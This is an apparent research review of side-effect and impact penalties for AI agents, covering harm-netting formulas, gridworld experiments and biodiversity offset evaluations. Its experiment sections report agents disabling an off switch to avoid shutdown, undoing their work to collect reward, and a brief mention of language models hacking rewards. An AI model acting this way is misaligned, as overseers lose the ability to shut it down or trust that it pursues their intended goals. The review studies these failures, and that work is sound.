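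The penalty counts other harms but gives them too little weight. The basic formula weights every state equally, though people care far more about some states than others. Krakovna and colleagues leave the weights to future work and suggest learning them from human feedback. Lindner and colleagues consider how to choose the values an open problem, since designers can get them wrong just as they can get the original reward wrong.

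Even with a perfect list and perfect weights, the agent can still cause harm to gain task reward. In the earlier example, with β at 3, the agent took two extra steps to spare the vase. If the detour takes four extra steps, at one point each, the agent breaks the vase, because doing so saves 4 points and incurs a penalty of 3. In general, it will cause any harm that earns it more task reward than β times the deviation, so task reward can still offset the penalty even when side effects cannot offset each other.

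Krakovna and colleagues deliberately let a large enough reward outweigh the penalty for impact, since a strict rule against irreversible change would forbid breaking eggs to make an omelette. Lindner and colleagues note that scaling the penalty can reproduce a fixed limit on impact if the designer sets the scale factor exactly right. But the right value depends on how much the agent can gain by exceeding the limit, so a scale factor that works in one setting may be too low in another.

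### Counting harm separately from benefit

Harms and benefits can also cancel across possible outcomes. Richens, Beard and Thompson (2022), in *Counterfactual harm*, illustrate this with a disease that kills half of untreated patients. Treatment 1 cures 60% of patients and does nothing for the rest. Treatment 2 cures 80% and kills 20%. Under either treatment, 80% of patients survive, so an agent that maximizes survival has no preference between them.

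The two treatments produce the same number of survivors in different ways. Without treatment, 50 of the 100 patients would have lived. Treatment 1 saves 30 of the other 50 and kills nobody who would have lived. Treatment 2 saves 40 of those who would have died but kills 10 who would have lived, assuming that a fatal reaction is equally likely in both groups. Each treatment therefore saves a net 30 lives (30 − 0 and 40 − 10). Richens and colleagues prove that, in general, an action's expected benefit minus its expected harm equals its advantage in expected utility over the default action. An agent that maximizes expected utility will therefore accept any extra harm that comes with an equal extra benefit.

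They define the harm of an action that led to outcome y by comparing it with a default action, here no treatment:

**h = Σ<sub>y′</sub> P(y′) × max{0, U(default action, y′) − U(chosen action, y)}**

P(y′) is the probability that the default action would have led to outcome y′, given everything that actually happened, and U is the utility of the person affected. The agent then maximizes **V = U − λh**, where λ sets the extra weight given to harm. Treatment 1 scores 0.8 and treatment 2 scores 0.8 − 0.1λ, so the agent chooses treatment 1 whenever λ is positive.

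Richens and colleagues applied the method to a model of the antipsychotic drug aripiprazole, built from clinical trial data. Compared with the dose that had the greatest average effect, a lower dose cut expected harm by 90% and gave up only 2% of the benefit. They also prove that, under mild conditions, any objective based on outcomes alone will lead to needless harm after some change in the environment, even if the agent retrains in the new environment.

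The formula alone does not stop the agent from offsetting a broken vase with a mended chair, because it compares only the overall utility of each outcome. If a whole vase and a sound chair are each worth 1 to their owner, the owner has a total of 1 with or without the agent, and the harm is zero. Richens and colleagues offer a second version that counts only effects along selected causal paths. In their example, Alice steals money from Bob, and Eve gives him the same amount out of pity. The total effect of the theft on Bob is zero, but if the calculation holds Eve's gift fixed, the harm is the full sum stolen. Holding the chair's repair fixed would likewise give a harm of 1 for the vase.

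Beckers, Chockler and Halpern (2022), in *A Causal Analysis of Harm*, object that this freedom to choose paths lets modellers tailor the result. They also object that the default action can never count as harmful, even when a doctor follows standard guidelines and the patient has a disastrous allergic reaction. Richens and colleagues reply that the default is only a point of comparison, and that no action is worse than itself. They say that finding out what the drug did to the patient requires comparing it with no drug.

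The reply works for judging a past event, but an agent needs a fixed default before it acts. In *Quantifying Harm* (2022), the same three critics point out that if the default is no treatment, a doctor who treats nobody harms nobody. Under the formula, no treatment scores 0.5 and treatment 2 scores 0.8 − 0.1λ, so if treatment 2 is the only one available, the agent withholds it whenever λ is above 3. Then 50 patients in 100 die instead of 20. Richens and colleagues used λ values of 10 and 100 in the aripiprazole study.

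Beckers and colleagues prefer to measure harm against a default level of utility, such as good health, so that withholding an effective cure can count as harm. But this measure again lets a benefit cancel a harm. Richens and colleagues note that once Eve has repaid Bob, he is back at his default level, and the theft no longer counts as harmful.

Harm is also hard to measure, because nobody can both treat and not treat the same patient. If 50% of untreated and 80% of treated patients survive in a trial, the treatment could have killed no one who would have lived without it, or as many as 20 in every 100 patients. To choose a figure in that range, the agent needs a causal model of who reacts and why, which the trial alone can't supply.

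### The case for netting

The strongest reason to let benefits cancel harms is that refusing to do so can lead to more deaths. *Perspectives on harm in personalized medicine* (2023) states that when the outcome is death, a policy that gives harm extra weight will usually let more people die than one based only on outcomes. It quotes the statisticians Dawid and Senn, who call the counterfactual approach "dangerously misguided". Some people weigh harm more heavily, and *An Axiomatic Foundation for Decisions with Counterfactual Utility* (2026) shows that unequal weights can explain a common pattern in their decisions. That does not settle whether an agent should do the same when more people would die as a result.

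Rules that ignore gains can also forbid sensible acts. Beckers and colleagues describe a case in which Bob's self-driving car finds a stationary vehicle ahead, too close for him to react. The car steers into the safety fence, injuring him slightly. Had it done nothing, the crash would have hurt both drivers much more. Compared with that outcome, the only loss is the damage to the fence. A penalty on losses counts that damage but not the injuries avoided, so unless the task reward covers the drivers' safety, the car scores better by driving on. A penalty on absolute change is worse, because it also penalizes the car for preventing the more serious injuries. Lindner and colleagues similarly object that an impact penalty would discourage an agent from removing carbon dioxide from the air, even if it found a free way to do so.

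But netting also permits trades that hardly anyone would accept. In another example from Beckers and colleagues, a hospital could kidnap Billy, a healthy passer-by, and use his organs to save five patients. This increases summed utility, since five lives are saved and one is lost. If the default is that everyone stays in their current state of health, taking the organs harms Billy, while leaving him alone harms nobody. Offset policies often require gains to be of the same kind as the losses, but this rule would not protect Billy, since the hospital is trading lives for lives.

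Bob suffers the small injury and also escapes the large one, whereas Billy bears the whole loss and other people get the gain. A sum over the whole world leaves out this difference. A designer who wants the car to hit the fence and the hospital to leave Billy alone would have to keep a separate account for each person and let benefits offset harms only within the same account.

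## Experiments: which penalties made agents undo their work

In theory, an agent will put a rescued vase back on the belt if its penalty uses the inaction baseline. Between 2018 and 2020, researchers trained agents in simulated worlds to test whether they would learn to do this. Many did, although agents with no penalty almost always kept the vase safe.

### The DeepMind gridworlds

Krakovna and colleagues reported the most complete comparison in the 2019 revision of their paper. They used gridworlds, small simulated worlds made of squares. Two were the conveyor-belt worlds described earlier, Sushi and Vase. In the third, Box, a box blocks the way to the goal. The agent can take the shortest path by pushing the box down into a corner, where it gets stuck for good, or take a slightly longer path by pushing the box to the right. The fourth world, which Turner and colleagues designed, has an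 off switch that ends the episode before the agent can reach the goal unless the agent disables it.

The agents learned by tabular Q-learning. Each one kept a table of the reward it expected from every action in every state, and updated the table after every move. Each run lasted 10,000 episodes. The agent acted at random at first, did so less and less often over the first 9,000 episodes, and then always took the action with the highest estimate. The results are averages over 20 runs with different random seeds.

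The team combined each of the three baselines with three deviation measures: relative reachability, attainable utility and unreachability, which depends only on how hard it is to get back to the baseline state. Some versions discounted distant states, and some counted only losses instead of absolute change. There were eight versions for each baseline, or 24 penalties in all.

A score hidden from the agent measured how well it had done what the designer intended. A score of 1 is the best possible behavior, and 0 is the bad behavior that each world was built to reveal: taking the sushi, letting the vase break, cornering the box or disabling the switch.

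An agent with no penalty scored 0.8 on Sushi, 0.98 on Vase and 0 on Box. Only Box needed a penalty to correct a serious fault, so Sushi and Vase mainly tested whether a penalty would create a new one.

The table shows the cases in which the eight versions gave different results. "Pass" means a score close to 1.

| Penalty | Sushi, starting-state baseline | Vase, inaction baseline | Box, every baseline | Off switch, inaction baseline |
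|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Unreachability, discounted** | Pass | Fail | Fail | Pass |
| **Unreachability, undiscounted** | Pass | Pass | Fail | Pass |
| **Relative reachability, discounted, losses only** | Fail | Fail | Pass | Fail |
| **Relative reachability, discounted, absolute change** | Fail | Fail | Pass | Pass |
| **Relative reachability, undiscounted, losses only** | Fail | Pass | Pass | Fail |
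| **Relative reachability, undiscounted, absolute change** | Fail | Fail | Pass | Pass |
| **Attainable utility, discounted, losses only** | Fail | Mixed | Pass | Fail |
| **Attainable utility, discounted, absolute change** | Fail | Fail | Pass | Pass |

All eight versions passed Sushi with either inaction baseline and Vase with the starting-state or stepwise baseline. They also left the off switch alone with the starting-state baseline. The team had no off-switch results for the stepwise baseline because their way of calculating rollouts did not work in that world.

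### Why some penalties kept the vase safe

With the inaction baseline, agents penalized using the discounted versions of unreachability and relative reachability scored 0 on Vase. Under these measures a rescued vase always leaves a small deviation, so the agents collected 50 points and then put the vase back.

Agents kept the vase safe under undiscounted unreachability and undiscounted, loss-only relative reachability, because neither penalizes a change that the agent can reverse. The undiscounted version of relative reachability that counted absolute change still failed, because it also penalizes gains in reachability, and rescuing the vase makes states with an intact vase newly reachable.

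The "mixed" result came from an agent that undid its work only some of the time. Krakovna and colleagues thought its training had probably not settled on a stable policy, so the result is weak evidence that the penalty itself discourages agents from undoing their work.

The loss-only versions of relative reachability and attainable utility failed the off-switch test with the inaction baseline because they do not count what an agent gains by avoiding shutdown.

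The inaction baseline did worse overall than the Vase column suggests, because no penalty that used it passed all three of the Vase, Box and off-switch tests. With undiscounted unreachability, the agent kept the vase safe but pushed the box into the corner. With undiscounted, loss-only relative reachability, it kept the vase safe and moved the box correctly, but disabled the off switch.

Some of the passes are also weak evidence that the penalty works. Unreachability passed Sushi because the moving belt puts the starting state out of reach whatever the agent does, so the penalty was always at its maximum and had no effect on the agent's choices. It failed Box for a similar reason. The agent can't restore the starting state whichever way it pushes the box, so it received the full penalty either way and took the shorter path.

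For each penalty in each world, the team tried eight values of the scale factor β between 0.1 and 300 and kept the one with the highest hidden score over the last 100 episodes. A real designer couldn't do this, since anyone able to measure the hidden score could use it as the reward. The passes therefore show the penalties at their best. The same procedure makes the failures more convincing, because a score of 0 means that even the best of the eight values led to the bad behavior. This agrees with the earlier arithmetic, in which no positive penalty kept the vase safe.

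The agents also had a perfect model of the world, which gave them the outcome of doing nothing. A robot in a real kitchen would have to estimate that outcome.

The researchers built these worlds to make particular faults easy to see, and called them a proof of concept. In Vase, the agent loses no reward by moving and receives the whole reward at once, conditions that most favor undoing. The experiment shows that the fault can occur and why, but not how common it would be in ordinary tasks. None of the four worlds contained a case like the open door, where the agent should undo something. The stepwise baseline, combined with relative reachability or attainable utility, passed all three of its tests, partly because none of them tested its known weakness.

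### Changing one design choice at a time

Turner and colleagues had already tested their own penalty, attainable utility preservation, in five gridworlds. This penalty combines the attainable utility measure with absolute change and the stepwise baseline. The agent earned 1 point for completing its task and lost 2 points on a hidden score if it caused the side effect. The team drew 30 auxiliary reward functions at random and trained the agents' estimates of them over 6,000 episodes. Most of the agents then planned nine steps ahead with a perfect model of the world.

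The team also removed or replaced one part of the penalty at a time, so if the behavior changed, that part was very likely the cause.

| Agent | Keeps crate out of corner | Avoids hitting a person | Leaves off switch alone | Keeps rescued vase safe | Lets a pallet reach its user |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Full method** | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| **With inaction baseline** | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |
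| **With starting-state baseline** | Yes | Yes | No | Yes | No |
| **With losses only** | Yes | Yes | No | Yes | Yes |
| **Without planning ahead** | Yes | Yes | No | Yes | Yes |
| **Relative reachability, inaction baseline, losses only** | Yes | Yes | No | No | Yes |
| **No penalty** | No | No | No | Yes | Yes |

Switching from the stepwise baseline to the inaction baseline, with no other change, made the agent put the vase back. The agent with no penalty kept the vase safe, as in the DeepMind study.

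The agent that didn't plan ahead disabled the off switch because its penalty compared acting with doing nothing for a single step. Suppose its only auxiliary goal is to stay switched on, which earns 1 point per step, and the discount factor is 0.996. Disabling the switch now is worth 1/(1 − 0.996) = 250 points. Doing nothing now is worth 249, because the agent could still disable the switch on its next move. The penalty is therefore based on a difference of only 1 point. If it instead compared disabling the switch with doing nothing until shutdown, the difference would be 250.

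With the starting-state baseline, Turner and colleagues' agent disabled the off switch, while Krakovna and colleagues' agents left it alone. The penalty's scale factor, λ, may explain the difference. Turner and colleagues used 0.67 by default and found that their agent spared the switch only when λ was above 1. At that level, the agent would never finish a task by reaching a goal, because doing so ends the episode and leaves it unable to earn any auxiliary reward. The scaled penalty then equals λ, so the agent's score, 1 − λ, is negative. Krakovna and colleagues tuned λ separately for each world, so they could use a high value for the off switch and a lower one elsewhere, which a designer who has to choose one value in advance can't do.

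### A larger game

Gridworlds like these have only dozens of states. *Avoiding Side Effects in Complex Environments* (Turner, Ratzlaff and Tadepalli, 2020) applied the method to SafeLife, a game with billions of states. SafeLife is based on Conway's Game of Life, in which cells on a grid live or die depending on how many living neighbors they have. The agent earns reward by building patterns in marked areas or by removing red cells. Fragile green patterns nearby do not affect the reward. The side-effect score measures how far the green cells end up from where they would have been without the agent, and disturbing one pattern adds about 4 points.

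The gridworld agents had used 30 auxiliary reward functions, but these agents used only one. A neural network learned to compress each view of the game into a single number, which served as the auxiliary reward. The agents trained for five or six million steps on sets of eight randomly generated boards. The table compares them with agents that used the same learning algorithm without a penalty.

| Task | Reward | Side effects |
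|---|---|---|
| **Build patterns, few green cells** | Higher | 28% as many |
| **Build patterns, more green cells** | Lower | 63% as many |
| **Remove red cells** | About the same | About 75% as many |
| **Build patterns, with cells appearing at random** | 111% as much | 39% as many |

A simpler penalty, which counted every cell that differed from the start, reduced side effects more in two of the three tasks without random growth. But agents trained with it earned less reward in those tasks, and usually earned none in the task with random growth. The team adjusted its settings on the first task only and then applied them to the others, so these results depend less on tuning than those from the DeepMind gridworlds. However, the team tested the agents on the same boards it had used to train them.

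The improvement in side effects is weak evidence about whether agents undo their work. *SafeLife 1.0* explains that the game rewards the agent for the goals that are complete at any given moment, so an agent that destroys a pattern it was rewarded for building loses those points again. Agents would therefore have had little reason to undo their work even with the inaction baseline. In Vase, by contrast, the agent kept its 50 points whatever happened next.

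To run at this scale, Turner and colleagues also stopped having the agent plan ahead and returned to the single-step comparison that had failed the off-switch test. SafeLife has no off switch, so the experiment couldn't show whether this weakness remained.

The side-effect score allows a limited form of netting. If a green cell disappears and nothing replaces it, the score rises by 1. If another green cell appears one square away, the two events count as a short move and the score rises by only about 0.2. This is harmless if the score is used only for testing, because an agent that never trains on it has no reason to exploit it. *SafeLife 1.0* warns researchers against using the score as a training penalty, because agents would then learn to satisfy the test without learning to avoid side effects in general.

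*Safety Aware Reinforcement Learning (SARL)* (2020) continued with SafeLife, noting that earlier work had mostly stayed in simple gridworlds.

### Rewarding the agent for future tasks

Also in 2020, Krakovna and colleagues tested a method that rewards an agent for staying able to do later tasks. At each step, the agent estimated how quickly it could reach each goal in a sample of 10 possible future goals. In the version with a baseline, it received full credit for a goal if it could reach it at least as quickly as an agent that had done nothing since the start. The researchers compared this method with no added reward and with a reward for being able to return to the starting state.

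They used Sushi, Box and a different world also called Vase, in which a vase stands still on the shortest path to the goal. They added two puzzles in which the agent collects two or three coins and may push boxes into places it can't retrieve them from. Training lasted 50,000 episodes in the simpler worlds and up to a million in the puzzles.

With no added reward, the agent caused one side effect per episode in Vase and in Box, two in the two-coin puzzle and three in the three-coin puzzle. The reward for being able to return to the start prevented the side effect in Vase but none of the others, because the agent could not complete the other tasks without doing something irreversible. The future-task agents caused no side effects in Vase, Box or the two-coin puzzle. They took the sushi in every episode when they had no baseline and in none when they had one.

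These results come from an exact calculation, which ran out of memory on the three-coin puzzle. A neural network that approximated the calculation handled all five worlds but was less reliable. It caused an average of 0.12 side effects per episode in Vase, 0.22 in Box, 0.53 in the two-coin puzzle and 1.04 in the three-coin puzzle. Adding the baseline cut its interference with the sushi from 0.64 to 0.05 per episode.

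This study overcame two limits of the earlier one. The agents learned from experience what would happen if they did nothing, and the team got similar results when a perfect model supplied this information. The team also set the scale factor without looking at side effects. For the exact method, they chose the highest value that still let the agent earn its full task reward, a rule a real designer could follow.

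But none of the five worlds tested undoing. In a world without randomness, the method creates the same incentives as discounted, loss-only relative reachability with the inaction baseline, a combination that scored 0 on the original conveyor-belt Vase. Krakovna and colleagues acknowledged the problem in an appendix and proposed the remedy discussed earlier, rewarding the agent for as long as the vase is safe. They did not test this remedy, so the main recommendation for using the inaction baseline safely rests on argument and simple arithmetic.

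### Tests from 2025 and 2026

Researchers still use these penalties, but mostly to study other problems. In *Autonomous Alignment with Human Value on Altruism through Considerate Self-imagination*, Tong, Lu and colleagues (2025) placed an agent in a gridworld with large water vats. The agent had to reach a goal, and in some versions a person was trapped in a vat that the agent could smash. The penalty used the stepwise baseline and counted only losses.

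In one version, the trapped person's vat stood on the shortest path. An agent with no penalty rescued the person in 98.7% of episodes, apparently because smashing the vat was the quickest way through. With the penalty, the rescue rate was 0.3%. The broken vat counted as a loss that the rescue did not reduce, so the agent went around. When Tong and colleagues added a reward based on the trapped person's situation, the rescue rate rose to 99.8%. In another version, the agent also took a longer route to avoid smashing an empty vat.

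This is the opposite problem from harm trading. A penalty that lets no benefit cancel a harm can prevent a rescue that nearly everyone would want. Tong and colleagues fixed this by letting only one benefit, helping a trapped person, outweigh the damage. They did not test whether an agent could use that reward to offset unnecessary harm.

Language-model agents have also used a penalty of this kind. In *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight*, several smaller models score each action the main model might take. The penalty adds up how far each score differs from the score of a cautious alternative. Its scale factor rises after a violation and falls after a safe action, so violations settle near a target rate.

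One test of this method used two text adventure games from MACHIAVELLI, a benchmark that tracks unethical acts such as theft and deception. With a target of 10%, the violation rate in one game fell from 21.5% to 10.9%, and average reward fell from 54 to 49. In the other, violations fell from 30% to 8.2% and reward from 435 to 332. The same model played the games and labeled the violations, so both results depend on the accuracy of its labels. The method also kept violations near the target in a set of coding tasks.

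The paper also compares its adjustable scale factor with a fixed one in a gridworld where an agent may harm wildlife, which is plentiful in summer and scarce in winter. In a sample summer run of 70 steps, the agent with the fixed factor did more harm than the agent with the adjustable one (88 units against 61) and stood still for longer. In winter it did less harm (19 against 55) but visited fewer squares (19 against 36). These are single illustrative runs, but they show why a factor chosen for one set of conditions may not suit another. Adjusting the factor requires someone to detect violations as they happen, which is easier in a game with a list of forbidden acts than in a world where nobody can list every harm.

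Penalties studied outside this line of research have also had limited effects on language models. In *Large Language Models Hack Rewards, and Society* (2026), penalties narrowed or slowed the models' search for loopholes but did not change what the models were optimizing.

A limited search found no test of undoing or harm trading from 2025 or 2026, with language models or any other agents. The standard references are also old. *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance* (2026) gives four papers as examples of research on side effects, all from 2017 to 2020.

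The best evidence that penalties can make agents undo their work comes from the conveyor-belt vase experiments, in which two teams found the same fault and traced it to the same baseline. Harm trading has even less experimental support. None of the environments in the 2018–2020 studies was designed to test whether an agent would do an unrelated good deed to offset a harm.

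## Field evaluations: did biodiversity offsets achieve no net loss?

Harm trading was almost untested in the experiments with agents, but it is routine in biodiversity offsetting. Researchers have seldom checked whether the gains matched the losses. In their global review, *The ecological outcomes of biodiversity offsets under “no net loss” policies*, zu Ermgassen, Baker and colleagues (2019) screened 15,715 articles and found only 32 that reported observed outcomes of policies aiming for no net loss or better. The 32 came from five countries and covered about 2% of the mapped area of offsets worldwide.

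The evaluations contained 48 assessments of a policy or an individual offset. Seventeen found that the policy or offset had achieved no net loss, 15 found that it had not, and eight had results that depended on what the researchers measured. The other eight recorded only whether sites met their permit conditions, which a site can do without making up for the loss.

All the successes involved creating or restoring habitat, and all but one were in wetlands. None of the four forest studies found success, although about two-thirds of the world's offsets are in forests. None of the six studies of averted-loss offsets, which protect existing habitat, found success either. These two results are hard to separate, because most of the forest studies were about averted-loss offsets, and all of them came from Australia.

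### What an area count leaves out

Seven of the successful assessments covered whole offset programs, and all seven measured habitat area. Area is easy to measure but can hide a loss of quality. Suppose a developer drains 10 hectares of marsh with a quality score of 0.9 out of 1 and creates 15 hectares with a score of 0.4. The area of marsh grows by half, but area multiplied by quality falls from 9 to 6.

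The projects in the review seem to show this, since habitat quality was on average lower at offset sites than at the sites they replaced. Zu Ermgassen and colleagues also found that larger offsets did better. Of the 11 projects that created or restored more area than the developer destroyed, seven achieved no net loss on every measure, compared with two of the 12 that provided the same area or less. But six of the successes came from one Canadian study that multiplied the density of plants or animals by the area of the site. By that method, a site three times as large as the original achieves no net loss with a third as many invertebrates per square meter. Only three studies examined whether the habitat and species at an offset site resembled those that were lost.

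An offset program can also make up for the losses it covers while the wider landscape declines. Between 2001 and 2011, wetland banks in Florida restored 58,575 hectares, yet the state lost a net 5,600 hectares of wetland a year. One likely reason is that the federal rules cover only some wetlands, so developers can damage the others without buying offsets.

### Protecting habitat that was in little danger

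The New South Wales government approved the clearing of 21,928 hectares of native vegetation over 10 years and set aside 83,459 hectares as offsets, nearly four hectares for each one cleared. But *Outcomes from 10 years of biodiversity offsetting*, by Gibbons, Macintosh and colleagues, estimated that it would take 146 years to achieve no net loss in the area of vegetation. Averted losses made up 82% of the offset area, and the policy overstated how quickly they would accumulate.

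*Lessons from 10 years of biodiversity offsetting in New South Wales* (Gibbons, 2017) reports that the state's offset policy assumed unprotected vegetation would disappear at 0.50% a year, but the actual rate was 0.13%. If a developer cleared 10 hectares and protected 100, the protection would save half a hectare a year at the assumed rate. It would then make up for the clearing in about 20 years, compared with nearly 80 at the actual rate.

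Some of the expected loss should not have counted. Maron and colleagues give the example of a 100-hectare site with a 50% chance of destruction. Protecting it saves 50 hectares on average, so a developer could claim enough gain to clear 50 hectares elsewhere. But if the law would have required whoever destroyed the site to offset the damage, any loss of the 100 hectares would have come with a gain of 100 somewhere else. The expected total would then be the same without protection, so protecting the site adds nothing to compensate for the 50 hectares the developer clears. A working offset law thus removes part of the danger that gives averted-loss offsets their value. Gibbons similarly questions whether the New South Wales government can promise no net loss while assuming that development will keep causing losses.

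Habitat quality in New South Wales appeared to improve, with gains predicted in 10 of the 14 attributes assessed. But the policy combined the scores into one number, so gains in easily planted seedlings could offset the loss of mature trees, which are very hard to replace. This is harm trading within a single unit of account, like the imaginary chemical plant's switch from oxygen to poison.

Developers also tended to clear vegetation in fragmented landscapes and protect it in more intact ones. Gibbons expects this pattern to worsen the loss of birds and other mobile species.

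*Five years of offsetting native vegetation* (Gordon, Curtsdotter and colleagues, 2025) examined 1,395 assessments of development and offset sites from 2017 to 2023 under a later New South Wales scheme. The average offset was 4.9 times as large as the area developed. Active restoration, such as planting, accounted for less than 20% of the offset area and 7% of the credits. Most of the rest came from managing threats to vegetation already in moderate condition. Gordon and colleagues could not judge individual trades but concluded that the program as a whole was unlikely to achieve no net loss.

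Their main reason is that clearing is immediate, while the predicted gains take 20 years. Suppose developers clear 100 hectares every year, and each year's offsets replace 5 hectares annually for 20 years. Even if every offset works, the shortfall grows to about 1,000 hectares and stays there as long as clearing continues.

### Victoria's two comparisons

The New South Wales estimate of 146 years used the region's long-term clearing rate as its counterfactual. A regional average can be badly wrong for the land that owners choose to offer. *Evaluating the impact of biodiversity offsetting on native vegetation* (zu Ermgassen, Devenish and colleagues, 2023) addressed this problem in the neighboring state of Victoria by comparing offsets with specific pieces of land. It used satellite data from 2008 to 2018 to track tree and shrub cover on 3,203 hectares of early offsets.

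Their first comparison used statistical matching. They searched more than 364,000 parcels of land for those most like the offsets in rainfall, slope, soil, existing tree cover, distance from roads and similar features. This matching can't account for differences between owners, though. Someone who volunteers land for conservation may already like trees and have no plans to clear them.

The second comparison was with land that owners enrolled as offsets only at the end of the study period. These owners were probably more like the early volunteers, although their land was less similar. The table shows the extra tree and shrub cover that the offsets produced over 10 years.

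| Type of offset | Compared with matched land | Compared with future offsets |
|---|---|---|
| **Averted loss (2,702 hectares)** | No detectable effect | No detectable effect |
| **Regrowth (501 hectares)** | 138 hectares | 74 hectares |
| **Regrowth, leaving out one burned property** | 120 hectares | No clear effect |

Around 70% of the averted-loss sites lost no woodland in any year, and the same was true of the sites that became offsets later, so there was very little loss to prevent. The estimated gain from regrowth roughly halved when the comparison partly accounted for the owners' attitudes, and it became too uncertain to distinguish from zero when the researchers excluded a property that had burned in the 2009 bushfires. Vegetation can grow back quickly after a fire without an offset.

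Satellites could not show whether the offsets had improved the vegetation's condition, for instance by keeping out livestock or removing weeds. The researchers also lacked public records linking these offsets to the clearing they compensated for. They could not directly test whether the policy had met its goal of a net gain, but thought it unlikely that Victoria had achieved one.

Comparison land does not always decline, contrary to the usual assumption. In California, firms called species conservation banks sell credits for protecting the habitat of threatened species. Zu Ermgassen and colleagues describe a 2019 study that matched the banks' land with similar land and found that natural habitat had expanded less on the banks' land. The banks appeared to have prevented improvement, though most had no explicit goal of no net loss, so this was not a failure by their own standard.

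### Wetland banks in the United States

Developers who damage wetlands in the United States can buy credits from mitigation banks, which are mostly private firms that create, restore or improve wetlands. *Evaluation of Wetland Area Gains and Losses* (Inkinen, Coria and colleagues, 2023) compared 400 of these banks with 141 proposed banks that had withdrawn their applications. Applicants commonly withdrew because of disputes over ownership or possible effects on neighboring land. The owners in both groups had wanted to run a bank, so this comparison is fairer than one with landowners who never applied.

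The researchers inspected satellite and aerial images for farmland that had become wetland, and identified 20,054 acres at the 400 banks. Depending on the statistical model, between 15,900 and 19,080 of those acres were additional, meaning they would not have existed without the banks. Wetland at the sites was still there in 2020, in some cases 19 years after a bank had opened.

The program as a whole still seems to have lost wetland. Maron and colleagues report, from an earlier version of the study, that the area lost exceeded the area created by an average of 1,600 acres a year. Firms can also earn credits by improving existing wetlands, so a credit doesn't always represent an acre of new wetland. They relied on improvements more in regions with little cheap farmland to convert. Counting acres leaves out any benefit from those improvements, but it also treats each new acre as equal to the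 one it replaced. Inkinen and colleagues doubt that the new acres are as good, so they regard their estimate of the net loss as a minimum.

A replacement wetland may match the original in size and quality but be in the wrong place to prevent flood damage. In *Conservation Priorities and Environmental Offsets* (2023, revised December 2025), Aronoff and Rafey studied Florida's wetland markets from 1995 to 2020. They found that trading produced $2.4 billion in private gains for developers and wetland banks, compared with conserving the original wetlands, but also increased flood damage. Rafey explains in an interview, *Environmental market design*, that wetlands moved away from places where they had protected existing homes. Aronoff and Rafey calculated that a tax based on local flood risk would have prevented $1.6 billion of the damage and preserved more than two-thirds of the private gains.

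### The mine in Madagascar

The strongest evidence that an averted-loss offset can work comes from Ambatovy, a nickel and cobalt mine in Madagascar's eastern rainforest. The mine destroyed or badly damaged 2,064 hectares of forest. To compensate, the company paid for patrols, local forest management and alternative sources of income to protect four other areas where farmers were clearing land.

Devenish, Desbureaux and colleagues (2022), in *On track to achieve no net loss of forest*, divided the forest into squares 30 meters wide. They matched squares inside the four offsets with others in the region that faced similar pressure from farming, then compared how clearing changed in each group after protection began. They left out land within 10 kilometers of the offsets because farmers kept out of a protected area might have moved there. A separate check found no sign that they had.

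Protection reduced clearing by an estimated 58% a year. By January 2020 it had saved 1,644 hectares, or 79% of what the mine had destroyed, and at that pace the offsets would have made up the rest by the end of 2021. The 79% estimate is uncertain, with a 95% confidence interval of 33% to 151%. The overall reduction held up in 106 of 116 other versions of the analysis. Most of the benefit came from one area, Ankerana. Another area showed no significant effect, and the researchers could not assess a third on its own.

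Fast deforestation nearby made this result possible, since averted-loss offsets make up for damage sooner where people are destroying habitat faster. Once all four areas, which cover 28,740 hectares, were protected, this prevented the loss of about 265 hectares of forest a year, or 0.9% of their area. At the 0.13% annual rate of loss measured in New South Wales, the same areas would have lost only about 37 hectares a year without protection, so even perfect protection would have taken more than 50 years to make up for the mine.

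The mine may also have made its own offsets look better. It employed about 9,000 people, many of whom had moved to the area, and they needed food and fuel. If that demand led to more clearing in the comparison forest, the harm would have counted as a larger benefit from protection. Neither the company nor the researchers could isolate this effect.

The finding covers forest, and nobody has shown that the species living at the mine site avoided a net loss. The finding also depends on protection continuing after the company leaves, which the company expects to do between 2040 and 2050. People in four villages that researchers visited thought the company's help did not make up for losing access to the forest.

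### Whether offsets license damage

The evaluations above take the damage as given and measure whether the offset made up for it. Critics object more fundamentally that offsets are a "license to trash" because they allow projects that officials would otherwise have refused. If they are right, even an offset that replaces all the habitat a developer destroyed has not protected nature, since without the offset the original habitat would still be there.

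Maron and colleagues describe two kinds of evidence for the complaint. In Australia and North America, offsetting quickly became more common than avoiding damage. Research on planning decisions also found that allowing offsets gives developers and officials more room to negotiate, so officials can now consider projects they might once have refused outright.

Offsets also cost money, which gives developers a reason to do less damage. In one study, developers used software that calculated the offset they would owe for each layout of a project, and their final plans were substantially less damaging than their first ones. Much of this avoidance probably leaves no record, because a developer can drop a bad site before making a formal proposal. Research in South Africa, cited by zu Ermgassen and colleagues, found that many such decisions came out of informal talks with regulators. The low refusal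 rate that critics cite may therefore understate how much damage developers avoid.

One study in New South Wales and one in Florida compared damage before and after offset policies began, and neither found an increase. This is evidence against a large license effect. But Gibbons argues that clearing in New South Wales should have fallen, because an offset requirement puts a price on it, and it didn't. The total could also stay flat if offsets helped some projects through and discouraged others. Comparing the years before and after a policy can't separate these two effects, so the dispute is still open.

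### Are offsets worse than other conservation?

Maron and colleagues argue that offsets look bad partly because their goal is unusually explicit. A national park that prevents a little deforestation counts as a success, while an offset that prevents the same amount may count as a failure because it had to match a stated loss. Protected areas in Costa Rica prevented deforestation on about 10% of their land over 37 years, and those in Queensland on 10.5% over 30 years. In a large analysis of many kinds of conservation projects, about two-thirds improved on what would have happened without them.

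The Madagascar results support this argument. Devenish and colleagues compared Ambatovy's offsets with 136 other projects meant to slow tropical deforestation, and the offsets outperformed 97% of them. The researchers suggest this may be because the company had a measurable target and enough money to meet it, though they had no direct evidence for this.

The argument explains why offsets have a worse reputation than parks, but it doesn't excuse the shortfall. A new park that achieves nothing wastes some public money, whereas by the time an offset fails, a developer has already destroyed habitat in exchange for it, perhaps with a permit that officials would have refused had they known the offset would achieve nothing. Maron and colleagues acknowledge this difference.

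### Gaming, failed restoration and broken promises

An offset can fail for ecological reasons even when no one games the accounts. On a highway project in New South Wales, researchers checked whether superb parrots and squirrel gliders were using nest boxes and tree hollows, and the offset fell short for both species. Ecological failure was one of the two most common explanations in the 2019 global review, along with developers or land managers not carrying out the offset properly. Between 4% and 75% of sites or projects complied with their conditions, depending on the place and on what counted as compliance, and regulators rarely had the legal power to fine those that didn't.

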